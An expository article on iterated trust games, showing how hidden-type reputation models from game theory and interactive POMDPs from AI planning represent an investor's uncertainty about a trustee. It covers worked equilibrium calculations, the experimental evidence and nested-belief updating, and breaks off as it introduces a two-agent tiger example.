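# Iterated trust games and interactive POMDPs: modelling cooperation with a partner whose intentions are hidden

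## The trust game and the problem of an unknown partner

In a trust game, one player, the investor, can send money to another, the trustee. The amount grows before it reaches the trustee, who then decides how much to give back. Economists use the game to study trust and reciprocity between strangers. In the iterated version, the same two people play several rounds, so each can learn from what the other has done. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) is a mathematical model from artificial intelligence research. It describes an agent who must plan while unsure about the world and about what another agent wants and believes. The model suits the trust game because whether the investor should send money depends mostly on what kind of person the trustee is, which the investor cannot observe directly.

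### One round between strangers

Most later work builds on the "investment game" that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Each player started with $10. The investor could send any whole number of dollars, from 0 to 10, to a trustee in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much of the tripled sum to send back. If the investor sends x dollars and the trustee returns y, the investor ends with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y. Their combined total is 20 + 2x, so each dollar sent adds two to the total, and the trustee alone decides who gets them. If the investor sends all $10 and gets $20 back, both players end with $20, twice what they started with.

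Each pair played once, and neither the partner nor the experimenter could tell who had made which choice. Players therefore could not rely on reputation, contracts or the threat of punishment, which usually support trust.

Economists who assume selfish players predict that no money will change hands. They reason by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last decision to its first. The trustee decides last. Every dollar she returns costs her a dollar, and nothing comes afterwards to make up for it, so if she cares only about her own money she keeps everything, however much she received. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, state formally that keeping the whole sum is the trustee's dominant strategy, the one that pays her best whatever the investor does, and that an investor who works this out sends nothing.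 Both keep their original $10. The argument assumes that the trustee is selfish and that the investor knows it.

People did not play this way. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook page that summarises the experiment, 30 of the 32 investors sent something, five of them sent all ten dollars, and the average was $5.16. On average investors lost 50 cents by it, which puts the mean repayment at about $4.66. (The page itself prints $4.56, which does not fit its own figure for the loss.)

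The average conceals a split among the trustees. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than a dollar, twelve gave back a dollar or nothing, and another twelve gave back more than the investor had sent. An investor was therefore about as likely to meet a partner who would reward him as one who would keep all or most of the money.

Experiments consistently find that investors send some money, but not that they profit from doing so. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount investors send varies with details of the set-up, such as whether the partner is simulated, and that trustees' repayments vary with the size of the multiplier. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey in which the economist Colin Camerer judges a return to trust of around zero to be a fairly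 robust finding. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes two experiments in which investors sent 29% and 38% of their money and got back only 60% and 47% of what they had sent, possibly because those trustees had no starting money of their own.

Some of what investors send may be plain generosity, but how much they expect back clearly matters too. In *Gender Differences in Trust and Reciprocity*, Chaudhuri and Gangadharan ran the game with 100 participants in Melbourne and asked each investor who had sent money how much he or she expected back. Investors who expected more tended to send more, with a rank correlation of 0.58. They were asked after they had chosen, so a few may have adjusted their stated expectation to fit the decision, but the pattern is what one would see if investors decided how much to send by judging how trustworthy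 the trustee was likely to be.

In a second treatment, Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the original 32 pairs had done. Investors sent barely more, $5.36 on average, while the mean repayment rose to $6.46, an increase significant only at the 10% level. Jiang and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the amounts sent also varied less. An investor can learn from such a summary how trustees behave in general, but he needs to play with his own trustee more than once to learn how she behaves.

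### Ten rounds, and why repetition alone does not help

*Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, by Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, describes the repeated trust game used in most of the modelling work. Both players know that the game lasts ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and invests any whole number of them. The investment is trebled and passed to the trustee, who repays any whole number of the units she received. Over the whole game the investor receives 200 units, which full investment would turn into 600.

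Repeating the trust game gives a selfish trustee a reason to repay only if repayment can bring later investments. When both players are known to be selfish and know which round is last, it cannot. Suppose there are ten rounds. Round ten is the same as a one-round game: the trustee would keep everything, so the investor sends nothing, whatever happened before. Repaying in round nine therefore cannot bring an investment in round ten, so the trustee would keep everything in round nine too, and the investor, foreseeing this, again sends nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however many rounds there are. It does not apply if the players do not know which round will be last, because it has to start from a known last round.

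For this argument to hold, the players need to know a surprising amount about each other. In a one-round game, the investor only needs to know that the trustee is selfish. With two rounds, a selfish trustee can safely keep everything in round one if she knows that the investor knows she is selfish. Otherwise, a generous repayment might still win her an investment in round two. The investor can be sure that she will keep everything in round one only if he knows that she knows that he knows she is selfish. Each further round adds two layers of knowledge, so a ten-round game requires nineteen. It is hard to believe that two strangers in a laboratory know this much about each other.

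*The three R's of trust* (Montague, Lohrenz and Dayan, 2015) reports that investors typically send 40 to 60% of their money when they know next to nothing about the trustee, and that trustees reciprocate. Assuming that players aren't purely selfish is only part of the solution. If investors knew that every trustee was fair, they would send everything, and the twelve trustees who gave back a dollar or less suggest that this would be a mistake. Trustees differ, and the investor does not know which kind he is playing with.

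### Types and beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi worked out in the 1960s how to analyse such situations, which economists call games of incomplete information. Each player has a type, which consists of the preferences, beliefs, abilities and any other private information that determine that player's choices. (Ray and colleagues use "type" for the preferences alone.) Each player knows their own type and has a prior over the other's, which is a probability for each type the other might be. Harsanyi imagined a chance move before the game begins that assigns each player a type, which only that player sees. This turns ignorance about someone's character into uncertainty about a random draw, which probability theory can handle.

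In the simplest case, a trustee is either reliable, and repays an investment 90% of the time, or an opportunist, who repays 30% of the time. The investor starts with even odds. He invests, and she repays. To update his belief using Bayes' rule, he multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would repay, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the reliable type and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the opportunist. Dividing 0.45 by the total, 0.60, raises his belief that the trustee is reliable from 50% to 75%.

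Ray and colleagues describe a small trust game in which the investor's choice is easy to compute from the probability that the trustee plays fair. The investor can take a safe option worth 20 to each player or pass the decision to the trustee. If she plays fair, each gets 25. If she defects, he gets 15 and she gets 30. His expected payoff from passing is therefore 15 plus ten times the probability of fair play, which beats the safe 20 when that probability is above one half. If fair play is treated as repayment, even odds between the types give a 60% chance of repayment, and passing is worth 21. After one repayment the chance rises to 75%, and passing is worth 22.5.

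Had the trustee defected instead, the belief in a reliable partner would have dropped from 50% to 12.5%, the chance of repayment next time to 37.5%, and the value of passing to 18.75. An investor who looks only at the next round then takes the safe option. He also stops learning, because he no longer sees the trustee's choices and cannot find out whether she was a reliable type who happened to defect. An investor who thinks about later rounds may therefore accept a small expected loss now to see what the trustee does. In this example he would need patience, because one repayment after the defection lifts his belief only to 30% and the chance of another repayment to 48%, still below one half.

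The example leaves out the trustee's beliefs. Ray and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with what the trustee thinks of the investor, then what she thinks he thinks of her, then what she thinks he thinks she thinks of him, with no natural stopping place. Economists deal with this sequence by assuming that all players start from the same prior over types and that this is common knowledge. There is then at least one Bayes–Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every type does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others. Finding one is NP-hard in general, which in practice means that the computation can become unmanageable as the game grows, and Ray and colleagues regard it as infeasible for complex games of many rounds.

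### The same problem as planning under uncertainty

Researchers in planning met the investor's difficulty from another side. A Markov decision process describes a single agent acting in a world that moves from state to state, where the next state depends only on the present one and on the agent's action. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the version in which the agent cannot see the state. It has six parts:

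- a set of states s, one of which is the true one;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations o that the agent may receive;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o when action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

The agent wants as much reward as possible over all the steps to come. Since it cannot see the state, it carries a belief b, a probability for each state, and revises it after each action and observation:

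b′(s′) = k · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts the probability of each new state from the old belief and the possible effects of the action. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely and less to the others, and k rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The new belief contains everything in the agent's past that bears on its future, so the agent can plan from the belief without keeping the history.

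For the investor, the state is the trustee's type, an action is an amount to send, an observation is a repayment, and the expected reward is the money he expects to hold at the end of the round. The trustee's type does not change during the game, so the transition step leaves the belief unchanged, and the formula reduces to the multiplication that raised the probability from 50% to 75%. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats Harsanyi's opening chance move and adding an unknown fixed quantity to the state of a decision process as the same construction described in different terms.

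But the fit depends on the trustee having fixed odds of repaying, as if she were part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about learning algorithms, which can treat other agents as part of the environment without error while those agents' behaviour is fixed, but not once they are learning too. A trustee who knows that the investor is learning from her repayments has a reason to repay in order to influence what the investor believes about her.

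Ray and colleagues simulated a game in which the investor misjudged the trustee. The trustee could be more or less cooperative, which they modelled as how guilty she felt about ending up ahead, and the investor initially considered the two types equally likely. He invested 15 units in the first round and got 30 back, which raised his belief that she was the cooperative type to about 75%. In round two he was ready to send all 20 of his units. But she was the less cooperative type, and she soon began to return less. The investor had updated his belief correctly from his model of how each type behaves, but that model gave too little weight to an uncooperative trustee returning a lot early on in order to look cooperative.

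### What exactly is hidden

Three things may be hidden from an agent, and different models handle different ones. One is the state of the world. In the standard trust game, this is not hidden, because both players know the multiplier and see every amount sent and returned. But suppose the multiplier were a random number between one and five that only the trustee saw. If the investor sent 10 and got 10 back, the trustee could have returned everything she received or only a fifth of it, and the investor could not tell whether the low return was due to a low multiplier or to greed.

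Both the partner's aims and the partner's beliefs are hidden in every version of the game. Two trustees who care only about money can behave in opposite ways because they hold different beliefs about the investor. One expects him to keep sending money whatever she does, so she keeps everything. The other expects him to stop after the first poor repayment, so she repays well until close to the end. An investor who sorts trustees by aims alone will misjudge at least one of them. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) distinguishes a player's preference for equal outcomes, her beliefs about the partner's preference, and her beliefs about the partner's model of her. It also allows players to differ in how many rounds ahead they plan.

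An ordinary POMDP can store a trustee's aims as a hidden state. Her beliefs are harder to store because they change with every move the investor makes, and some of them are about the investor's own beliefs. To represent them, the state has to include a model of her as a reasoning agent, as it does in an I-POMDP.

According to Montague and colleagues, a trustee might repay because she fears punishment or hopes for reward, because she cares how the other person fares, or because she has calculated that cooperation benefits her for now. They argue that only the trustee who cares can be expected to stay trustworthy when circumstances change, but the investor often cannot tell from play which reason a trustee has. A trustee who cares and one who calculates may return the same sum in round three, even though only the one who cares will still have a reason to return anything in round ten.

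## How reputation sustains trust when types are hidden

A selfish trustee has good reason to imitate a caring one, as long as investors think she might be caring. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how far such imitation can go. They studied a repeated game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns each of them more in that round whatever the other does. If both players are known to be selfish and know which round is last, backward induction rules out any cooperation. The economists instead let one player assign a small probability to the other playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on that probability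 and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Two selfish players therefore cooperate most of the time in a long enough game.

The ceiling is very loose. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector, and the chance of a tit-for-tat partner is 10%. The formula then rules out defection only while more than 73 rounds remain, and only in equilibria where no other equilibrium is better for both players. It therefore guarantees nothing about a ten-round game. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) solves a simpler game completely, and its method also solves a small trust game.

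### A ten-round game with a possibly honest trustee

In Ray and colleagues' small trust game, each player gets 20 if the investor plays safe. If the investor trusts the trustee, each gets 25 when the trustee repays, but the investor gets 15 and the trustee 30 when she doesn't. Suppose one trustee plays ten rounds, each against a new investor who has seen all the earlier rounds. There is a 10% chance that she is honest and always repays. Otherwise she is selfish and wants the largest total over the ten rounds. She knows her type, but the investors know only the 10% chance that she is honest.

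With these payoffs, an investor trusts if the chance of repayment is at least one half. That chance depends on what a selfish trustee does, which in turn depends on how later investors will react. Kreps and Wilson handle this circular dependence with a sequential equilibrium, which consists of a plan for each player and a belief at each point of the game. Each plan must be the player's best choice from every point onward, including points that play never reaches, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

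The game is solved backward from round ten, the last round. A selfish trustee keeps the money in that round, so the tenth investor trusts the trustee only if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to be honest.

Suppose that in round nine the investor believes the trustee is honest with probability p, where p is below one half. If a selfish trustee were sure to repay, the tenth investor would learn nothing from repayment and would refuse to trust her, so she would have given up 5 for no return. If she were sure to keep the money, the tenth investor would take repayment as proof of honesty and trust her, so she would do better to give up 5 now and gain 10 in the last round. Neither plan can be an equilibrium. Instead, she repays with a probability y that leaves the tenth investor indifferent between trusting and refusing. His belief that she is honest after a repayment is p / (p + (1 − p)y),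 and setting this equal to one half gives y = p / (1 − p). The ninth investor then expects repayment with probability p + (1 − p)y = 2p, which reaches one half when p is one quarter.

The same steps work for every earlier round. Write t for the belief in honesty that the next investor will need. If p is below t, a selfish trustee repays with the probability that lifts the belief exactly to t:

y = p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

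The total chance of repayment is then p/t, which is at least one half when p is at least t/2. The belief needed for trust therefore halves with each extra round, and is (1/2)^k with k rounds left, counting the current one. If p is above t, the next investor will trust her as long as she repays this one, so she repays for certain.

With a prior of 10%, play goes as follows. The last three rows apply if every investor so far has trusted and been repaid.

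| Round | Belief in honesty | Belief needed for trust | Chance of trust | Chance that a selfish trustee repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.10 | 0.001 rising to 0.031 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 1 | 7/9, about 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1/2 | 3/7, about 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0 |

Round seven is the first in which the trustee's reputation, 0.10, is below the 0.125 that the next investor will need. The formula gives y = (0.1 × 0.875) / (0.9 × 0.125) = 0.78. The seventh investor therefore expects repayment with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.80, so he still trusts her. If she repays, the belief rises to 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, the level the eighth investor needs.

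The trustee will randomise only if both choices are worth the same to her. Relative to a baseline of 20 a round, keeping the money earns her 10 now and nothing later, because it reveals that she is selfish. Repaying earns her 5 now and another 10 if the next investor trusts her, since she can keep the money then. If he trusts her with probability r, the two choices are equal when 5 + 10r = 10, so r is one half. The investors in rounds eight to ten expect to earn the same whether they trust her or not, so they lose nothing by trusting half the time. If one of them refuses, trust never returns, because the investors' belief that she is not selfish stays the same while the level needed to justify trusting her doubles.

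A selfish trustee earns 240 in this equilibrium, against 200 if everyone knew she was selfish. This requires only slight doubt about her type. In a game of 100 rounds, a prior probability of one in a thousand that she is not selfish is enough to make her repay for the first 90. If that probability is exactly zero, backward induction applies and no investor ever trusts her.

Kreps and Wilson derived their formulas for a chain store that may fight competitors who enter its markets. Competitors who fear the store stay out, so its reputation goes untested while it works. If one does enter, the store can rebuild its reputation by fighting. Investors, by contrast, test a trustee's reputation each time they trust her, and once they stop, she has no way to show them that she is trustworthy.

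The investors also gain nothing from experimenting. A patient investor may accept a small loss to learn about a trustee whose odds of repaying are fixed. Here, a selfish trustee whose reputation is too low repays just often enough for the investor to expect to break even in the next round, so he can't profit from what he learns. The same plans therefore remain an equilibrium if one investor plays all ten rounds. Kreps and Wilson report the same result for the chain store, provided the competitor's own payoffs are known.

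### Loans in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people play a game of this kind, presented as lending. In each of eight rounds, an investor decided whether to lend, and if he did, the trustee repaid or reneged. The trustee's payoff was usually higher for reneging, but with a small probability, which the experimenters controlled, it was higher for repaying. The theory predicts that trustees who gain by reneging will still repay early on and renege more and more often towards the end.

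After many repetitions of the eight-round game, play roughly matched this pattern, but trustees repaid more often and later in the game than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt suggest that investors brought a "homemade" prior. They behaved as if there were an additional 17% chance that the trustee preferred to repay, whatever payoffs the experimenters had given her. In the ten-round game above, such an addition would raise the prior from 10% to 27% and move the first possible betrayal from round seven to round nine.

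Some such belief is reasonable, since many of Berg and colleagues' anonymous trustees repaid when they had nothing to gain by it. But Camerer and Weigelt chose the figure of 17% to fit the behaviour it is meant to explain. The figure would be more convincing if it also explained behaviour in a game with different payoffs.

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the original payoffs. When they changed the trustee's payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Adding homemade priors could not correct the prediction, and the prior needed to explain the earlier experiment differed in size from the one they estimated from their own.

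The theory predicts, rather oddly, that late investors will trust a trustee more often when she is more tempted to keep the money, whereas one would expect real investors to become more careful. Suppose that keeping the money paid the trustee 35 in the ten-round game instead of 30. Her chances of repaying would stay the same, because they depend only on what keeps the investors undecided about trusting her. But the late investors would trust her two times in three instead of one in two, because a more tempted trustee needs a better prospect of future trust before she is indifferent between repaying and not.

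Results from the prisoner's dilemma fit the theory better. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it predicts behaviour well. Together, the experiments support the broad pattern of early cooperation and late betrayal much better than they support the exact probabilities.

This is perhaps to be expected, because nobody has a reason to hit the exact probabilities. A selfish trustee in round seven earns the same whether she repays with probability 0.78, with probability one half or for certain. The figure of 0.78 is correct only because it leaves the eighth investor indifferent, and it is hard to see how people would find such a number by reasoning.

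Players might instead learn the pattern by playing. In *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (2002), Camerer, Ho and Chong replaced equilibrium reasoning with a rule for learning from experience. In their model, some players foresee how others are learning and "teach" them, for instance by repaying early so that investors get used to trusting. The model predicted play in repeated trust games better than a version of the hidden-type theory in which players make random errors.

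The teaching model's advantage may be small, however. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2019) reports a similar comparison using 28 sessions and about 25,000 observations. The researchers first measured the share of honest and aggressive players in one-shot games, which left less room for choosing a convenient prior afterwards. The teaching model fitted only modestly better than the equilibrium model with errors. Investors who infer the trustee's type behave much the same as investors who merely get used to her repaying, at least over eight rounds.

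### What a patient trustee can count on

The ten-round solution assumes exactly two types. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a guarantee that holds under much weaker assumptions. In their game, which has no last round, one long-lived player faces opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. The long-lived player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is below one and a higher δ means she is more patient.

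The guarantee concerns what she could earn if she were able to commit herself publicly to one action for ever. Economists call the best such result her Stackelberg payoff. For the trustee it is 25, from committing to repay. Suppose opponents give some positive probability to a type who always takes that action. Then in any Nash equilibrium (a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own) even the ordinary type earns, on average per round, at least

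δ^κ · u* + (1 − δ^κ) · u_min

Here u* is the Stackelberg payoff and u_min is the least she can earn in a round while taking the committed action. The number κ depends on the prior probability of the committed type, but not on how patient she is or which other types are possible. As δ approaches one, the expression approaches u*.

The proof in Manea's *Reputation* (2016) limits how many times investors can refuse a trustee who always repays. Assume for now that investors see what the trustee decides even when they do not trust her. An investor refuses only if he thinks the probability of repayment is at most one half. If the trustee then repays, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that investors assign to her being the committed type. A probability that starts at 10% can double only three times before it would pass 100%, so she meets at most three refusals. In the worst case, these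 come in the first three rounds, when payoffs are discounted least. Even then, with δ = 0.95, her average payoff is at least about 24.3.

In the actual trust game, an investor who refuses does not see what the trustee would have done. Fudenberg and Levine warn that their result needs modifying when players do not move simultaneously, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. The trustee therefore loses the guarantee. If investors refuse from the start, they cannot distinguish an honest trustee from a selfish one, and the doubling never begins. With a 10% prior that the trustee is honest, there is a Nash equilibrium in which no investor ever trusts and the trustee earns 20 for ever, because each investor expects only an honest trustee to repay him and 10% is too low a probability to justify investing.

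Sequential equilibrium excludes this outcome in the ten-round game. If selfish trustees always kept the money, a single repayment would prove that the trustee was honest. Later investors would then trust her, so a selfish trustee would want to repay. The argument works only if some investor trusts her once, perhaps by mistake, and later investors draw the right conclusion from an unexpected event.

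Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns her average payoff measured from the start of the game, and her reputation may still not last. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study games where opponents see only a noisy signal of what the long-lived player did, as in the trust game with a hidden random multiplier. They prove that a player in such a game cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour, such as always repaying, that would not be an equilibrium of a single round if her type were known.

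Their games have simultaneous moves, but a trust game can illustrate the intuition. Suppose that investors react only to their current belief about the trustee, and that in some round a selfish trustee is certain to share fairly. An honest trustee would do the same, so investors learn nothing from the return and attribute a low one to bad luck. But then the selfish trustee could keep the money without reducing her earnings in later rounds, so she would keep it. She must therefore cheat at least some of the time, and over many rounds the low returns make investors almost certain that she is selfish.

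When investors see every choice clearly, as in the ten-round game, the trustee can repay with certainty for six rounds because investors would recognise a single betrayal. When they see only noisy signals of her choices, cheating does less damage to her reputation after a long good record, because one more bad signal hardly changes a settled belief.

The two theorems are compatible. Fudenberg and Levine fix the prior and consider increasingly patient players, while Cripps and colleagues fix both the prior and the players' patience and follow the game as it continues. A patient player can earn a great deal from her reputation before she uses it up. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs a source of continuing doubt about her type, such as a type that can change during the game.

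### Where the prior comes from, and which equilibrium people play

The ten-round solution requires all investors to start from the same 10% prior and the trustee to know that they do. If they started from 5% instead, the formulas imply that they would become undecided in round seven, one round before the trustee expected any refusal. The probabilities she had chosen would be wrong from then on. Real players have no announced prior, and the experiments suggest that they bring their own.

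The choice of types matters more than their probability. Kreps and colleagues get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that one player might play tit-for-tat. They also consider a player who merely enjoys cooperating when the partner cooperates too. If only one player might be like this, both defect throughout. If either might be, the players can cooperate until near the end, but there are also equilibria in which they never start. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst can get any result by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly enough, and they admit that game theory doesn't help with that choice.

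Cooperation does not require hidden types. Kreps and colleagues show that it can survive when both players know that neither plays tit-for-tat, as long as this is not common knowledge. One player pretends to be a tit-for-tat player, the other pretends to believe it, and both profit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that slight doubt about the number of rounds also allows cooperation. The same doubt allows almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure alone. So cooperation in a finite game is weak evidence that the players are reasoning about types.

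A given set of types can also support several equilibria. Kreps and Wilson describe a two-round version of the chain-store game in which competitors think it two-thirds likely that the store enjoys fighting. In one sequential equilibrium, the store gives way to the first competitor whatever its type, because the second competitor would take a fight as evidence that the store does not enjoy fighting. Bayes' rule allows this strange inference because fighting never happens in that equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson exclude the equilibrium by requiring that a fight never lower the belief that the store enjoys fighting. This requirement is sensible, but it is an extra assumption about how people interpret surprises.

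The repeated game that Ray and colleagues model is even harder, because the same investor plays all ten rounds and also has a hidden type. When Kreps and Wilson let both sides of the chain-store game have hidden types, each weak player randomises between giving in and holding out for one more round, while each side slowly becomes more confident that the other is strong. They call specifying this equilibrium in full "extraordinarily tedious", even though their game has only two types and two actions on each side. In the ten-round trust game, a trustee who receives 60 units can choose among 61 repayments.

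## How an interactive POMDP represents beliefs about another agent

An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) describes the problem from one agent's side and gives the best plan for that agent, given what it believes about its partner. Finding an equilibrium requires more, because the analyst has to fit together the plans and beliefs of every type of both players, which is laborious even in small games. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, proposed I-POMDPs for self-interested agents that share an uncertain environment and may have conflicting aims.

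Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add a description of the partner to the hidden state because an ordinary POMDP has no good way to store a partner's changing beliefs. The agent then learns about its partner the same way it learns about the world.

### The interactive state

The I-POMDP of an agent *i* who faces one other agent *j* has the same six parts as a POMDP, but several of them change:

I-POMDPᵢ = ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩

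- ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ is the set of interactive states. Each pairs a state s of the world with a model of *j*.
- A = Aᵢ × Aⱼ is the set of joint actions, one from each agent.
- Tᵢ(s′ | s, a), Ωᵢ and Oᵢ(o | s′, a) are the transition probabilities, the observations and the observation probabilities, as in a POMDP except that a is now a joint action.
- Rᵢ(is, a) is *i*'s reward for joint action a in interactive state is. It may depend on the model of *j*, so an agent can care what its partner believes, but usually only the state of the world matters.

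A model of *j* is anything that predicts *j*'s actions from what *j* has observed. It consists of *j*'s observations so far, a rule that turns any such history into probabilities for *j*'s next action, and a description of how *j*'s observations depend on the world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi distinguish models in which *j* acts for reasons from models in which it does not.

A subintentional model describes how *j* behaves without representing its beliefs or aims. The simplest gives every action the same probability. Fictitious play assumes that *j* draws its actions from a fixed distribution that *i* has to estimate. A more powerful model, the finite-state controller, moves between a few internal states according to what it observes, and its current state determines its action. Tit-for-tat, which Kreps and colleagues used as their unusual type, needs only two states, one for cooperating and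 one for defecting.

An intentional model treats *j* as a rational agent with a type, θ, in Harsanyi's sense. The type consists of *j*'s belief and *j*'s frame, which is everything else that determines *j*'s best choice: its actions and observations, its view of how the world works, its rewards and its optimality criterion. The optimality criterion specifies how *j* weighs rewards over time, for example by adding them up over a set number of rounds or discounting later ones. Two trustees who care only about money may have the same frame but different beliefs about what the investor will do.

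Intentional models are harder to use because *i* has to solve *j*'s planning problem to predict what *j* will do. But they let *i* predict changes in *j*'s behaviour as *j* learns or the last round approaches.

### What agents cannot do to each other

Without further restrictions, *i*'s action could change anything in the interactive state, including *j*'s beliefs and preferences. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule this out with two assumptions about autonomy: agents' actions don't directly change other agents' models (model non-manipulability), and agents can't directly observe one another's models (model non-observability). An investor who wants a trustee to believe he is patient must therefore do something she will see, such as investing again after a poor return, and let her draw her own conclusion.

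The assumptions also simplify the mathematics. Because actions directly affect only the world, and observations directly reveal only the world, T and O can be defined without reference to models. *j*'s belief changes only when *j* observes something. *j*'s frame never changes, so *j*'s preferences stay fixed even if *i* is unsure what they are. The framework would need an extension to handle types that can change during the game, which Cripps and colleagues suggest as a source of lasting reputation.

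Some cases that seem to violate these assumptions are consistent with them. If *i* can impair *j*'s hearing, for example, the quality of *j*'s hearing can be part of the state of the world, which actions may change. Later work has kept both assumptions. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) includes them when it restates the definition.

### Building the levels from the bottom

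No program can compute the behaviour of an agent with infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a finite number of levels, starting at level 0 with an agent that does not model its partner.

| Level | Hidden state | What the agent takes its partner to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | Noise in the environment |
| 1 | S × M₀ | A level-0 agent or a subintentional model |
| 2 | S × M₁ | An agent at level 0 or 1, or a subintentional model |
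| l | S × Mₗ₋₁ | An agent at any level below l, or a subintentional model |

The set M₀ contains all level-0 types and all subintentional models. Each higher set Mₗ contains the level-l types and everything in Mₗ₋₁. A level-2 investor can therefore consider both a trustee who models the investor and one who doesn't.

A level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP. It learns about the world and plans ahead, but it treats its partner's actions as chance events. Its solution gives probabilities for its own actions. A level-1 agent models its partner as a level-0 agent, so it uses these probabilities to predict the partner's actions and can then solve its own problem as a POMDP. A level-2 agent predicts a level-1 partner in the same way.

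Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, use a narrower version in which a level-l agent considers only partners exactly one level below. They also explain that one cannot easily rewrite the whole structure as a single ordinary POMDP and solve it with existing software, because the transition function would have to include how *j*'s nested beliefs change, and specifying that requires solving *j*'s models first.

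### Updating a belief about a partner who is also learning

After each round, *i* revises its belief about the world and about *j* together. This is harder than in a POMDP for two reasons. The world may have changed because of something *j* did, which *i* may not have seen, and *j* has made an observation of its own and changed its mind. With a = (aᵢ, aⱼ) for the joint action, the new belief is

b′(s′, θ′) = k · Σ b(s, θ) · Pr(aⱼ | θ) · Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) · Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, a) · τ(θ′ | θ, aⱼ, oⱼ) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a)

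The sum covers every earlier state s, every earlier type θ, every action aⱼ that *j* might have taken and every observation oⱼ that *j* might have made. Each term starts from b(s, θ), the probability *i* gave to that state and type before the round. The other factors follow the order in which *i* reasons:

1. *i* predicts *j*'s action by solving the planning problem of type θ. Pr(aⱼ | θ) is zero for any action that is not optimal for that type. If several actions are optimal, they share the probability equally.
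2. *i* predicts the world. Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the two actions together lead to state s′.
3. *i* predicts what *j* observes and how *j* revises its belief. Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, a) is the chance that *j* observes oⱼ. The factor τ is 1 if *j*, starting as type θ, would then hold exactly the belief in θ′, and 0 otherwise. Since frames do not change, only earlier types with the same frame as θ′ count.
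4. *i* corrects the prediction by its own observation, using Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a) and the rescaling constant k as in a POMDP.

If *i* is a level-2 agent, step 3 may require *i* to simulate *j*'s update as a level-1 agent, in which *j* predicts how a level-0 version of *i* updates. The level-0 update is an ordinary POMDP update, so the recursion stops there. A subintentional model of *j* contains no beliefs to revise, so *i* only adds the new observation to *j*'s history.

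Step 1 assumes that *j* never makes a mistake. If *i* can see *j*'s actions and *j* does something that none of the types *i* considers would do, every term of the sum is zero and the formula gives no new belief. An investor who is certain that every trustee is strictly rational could run into this problem after one unexpected repayment.

### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a two-agent version of the tiger game, a standard test problem for POMDPs. One of two doors hides a prize and the other a tiger. An agent gains 10 points if it opens the prize door and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a randomly chosen door for the next round.

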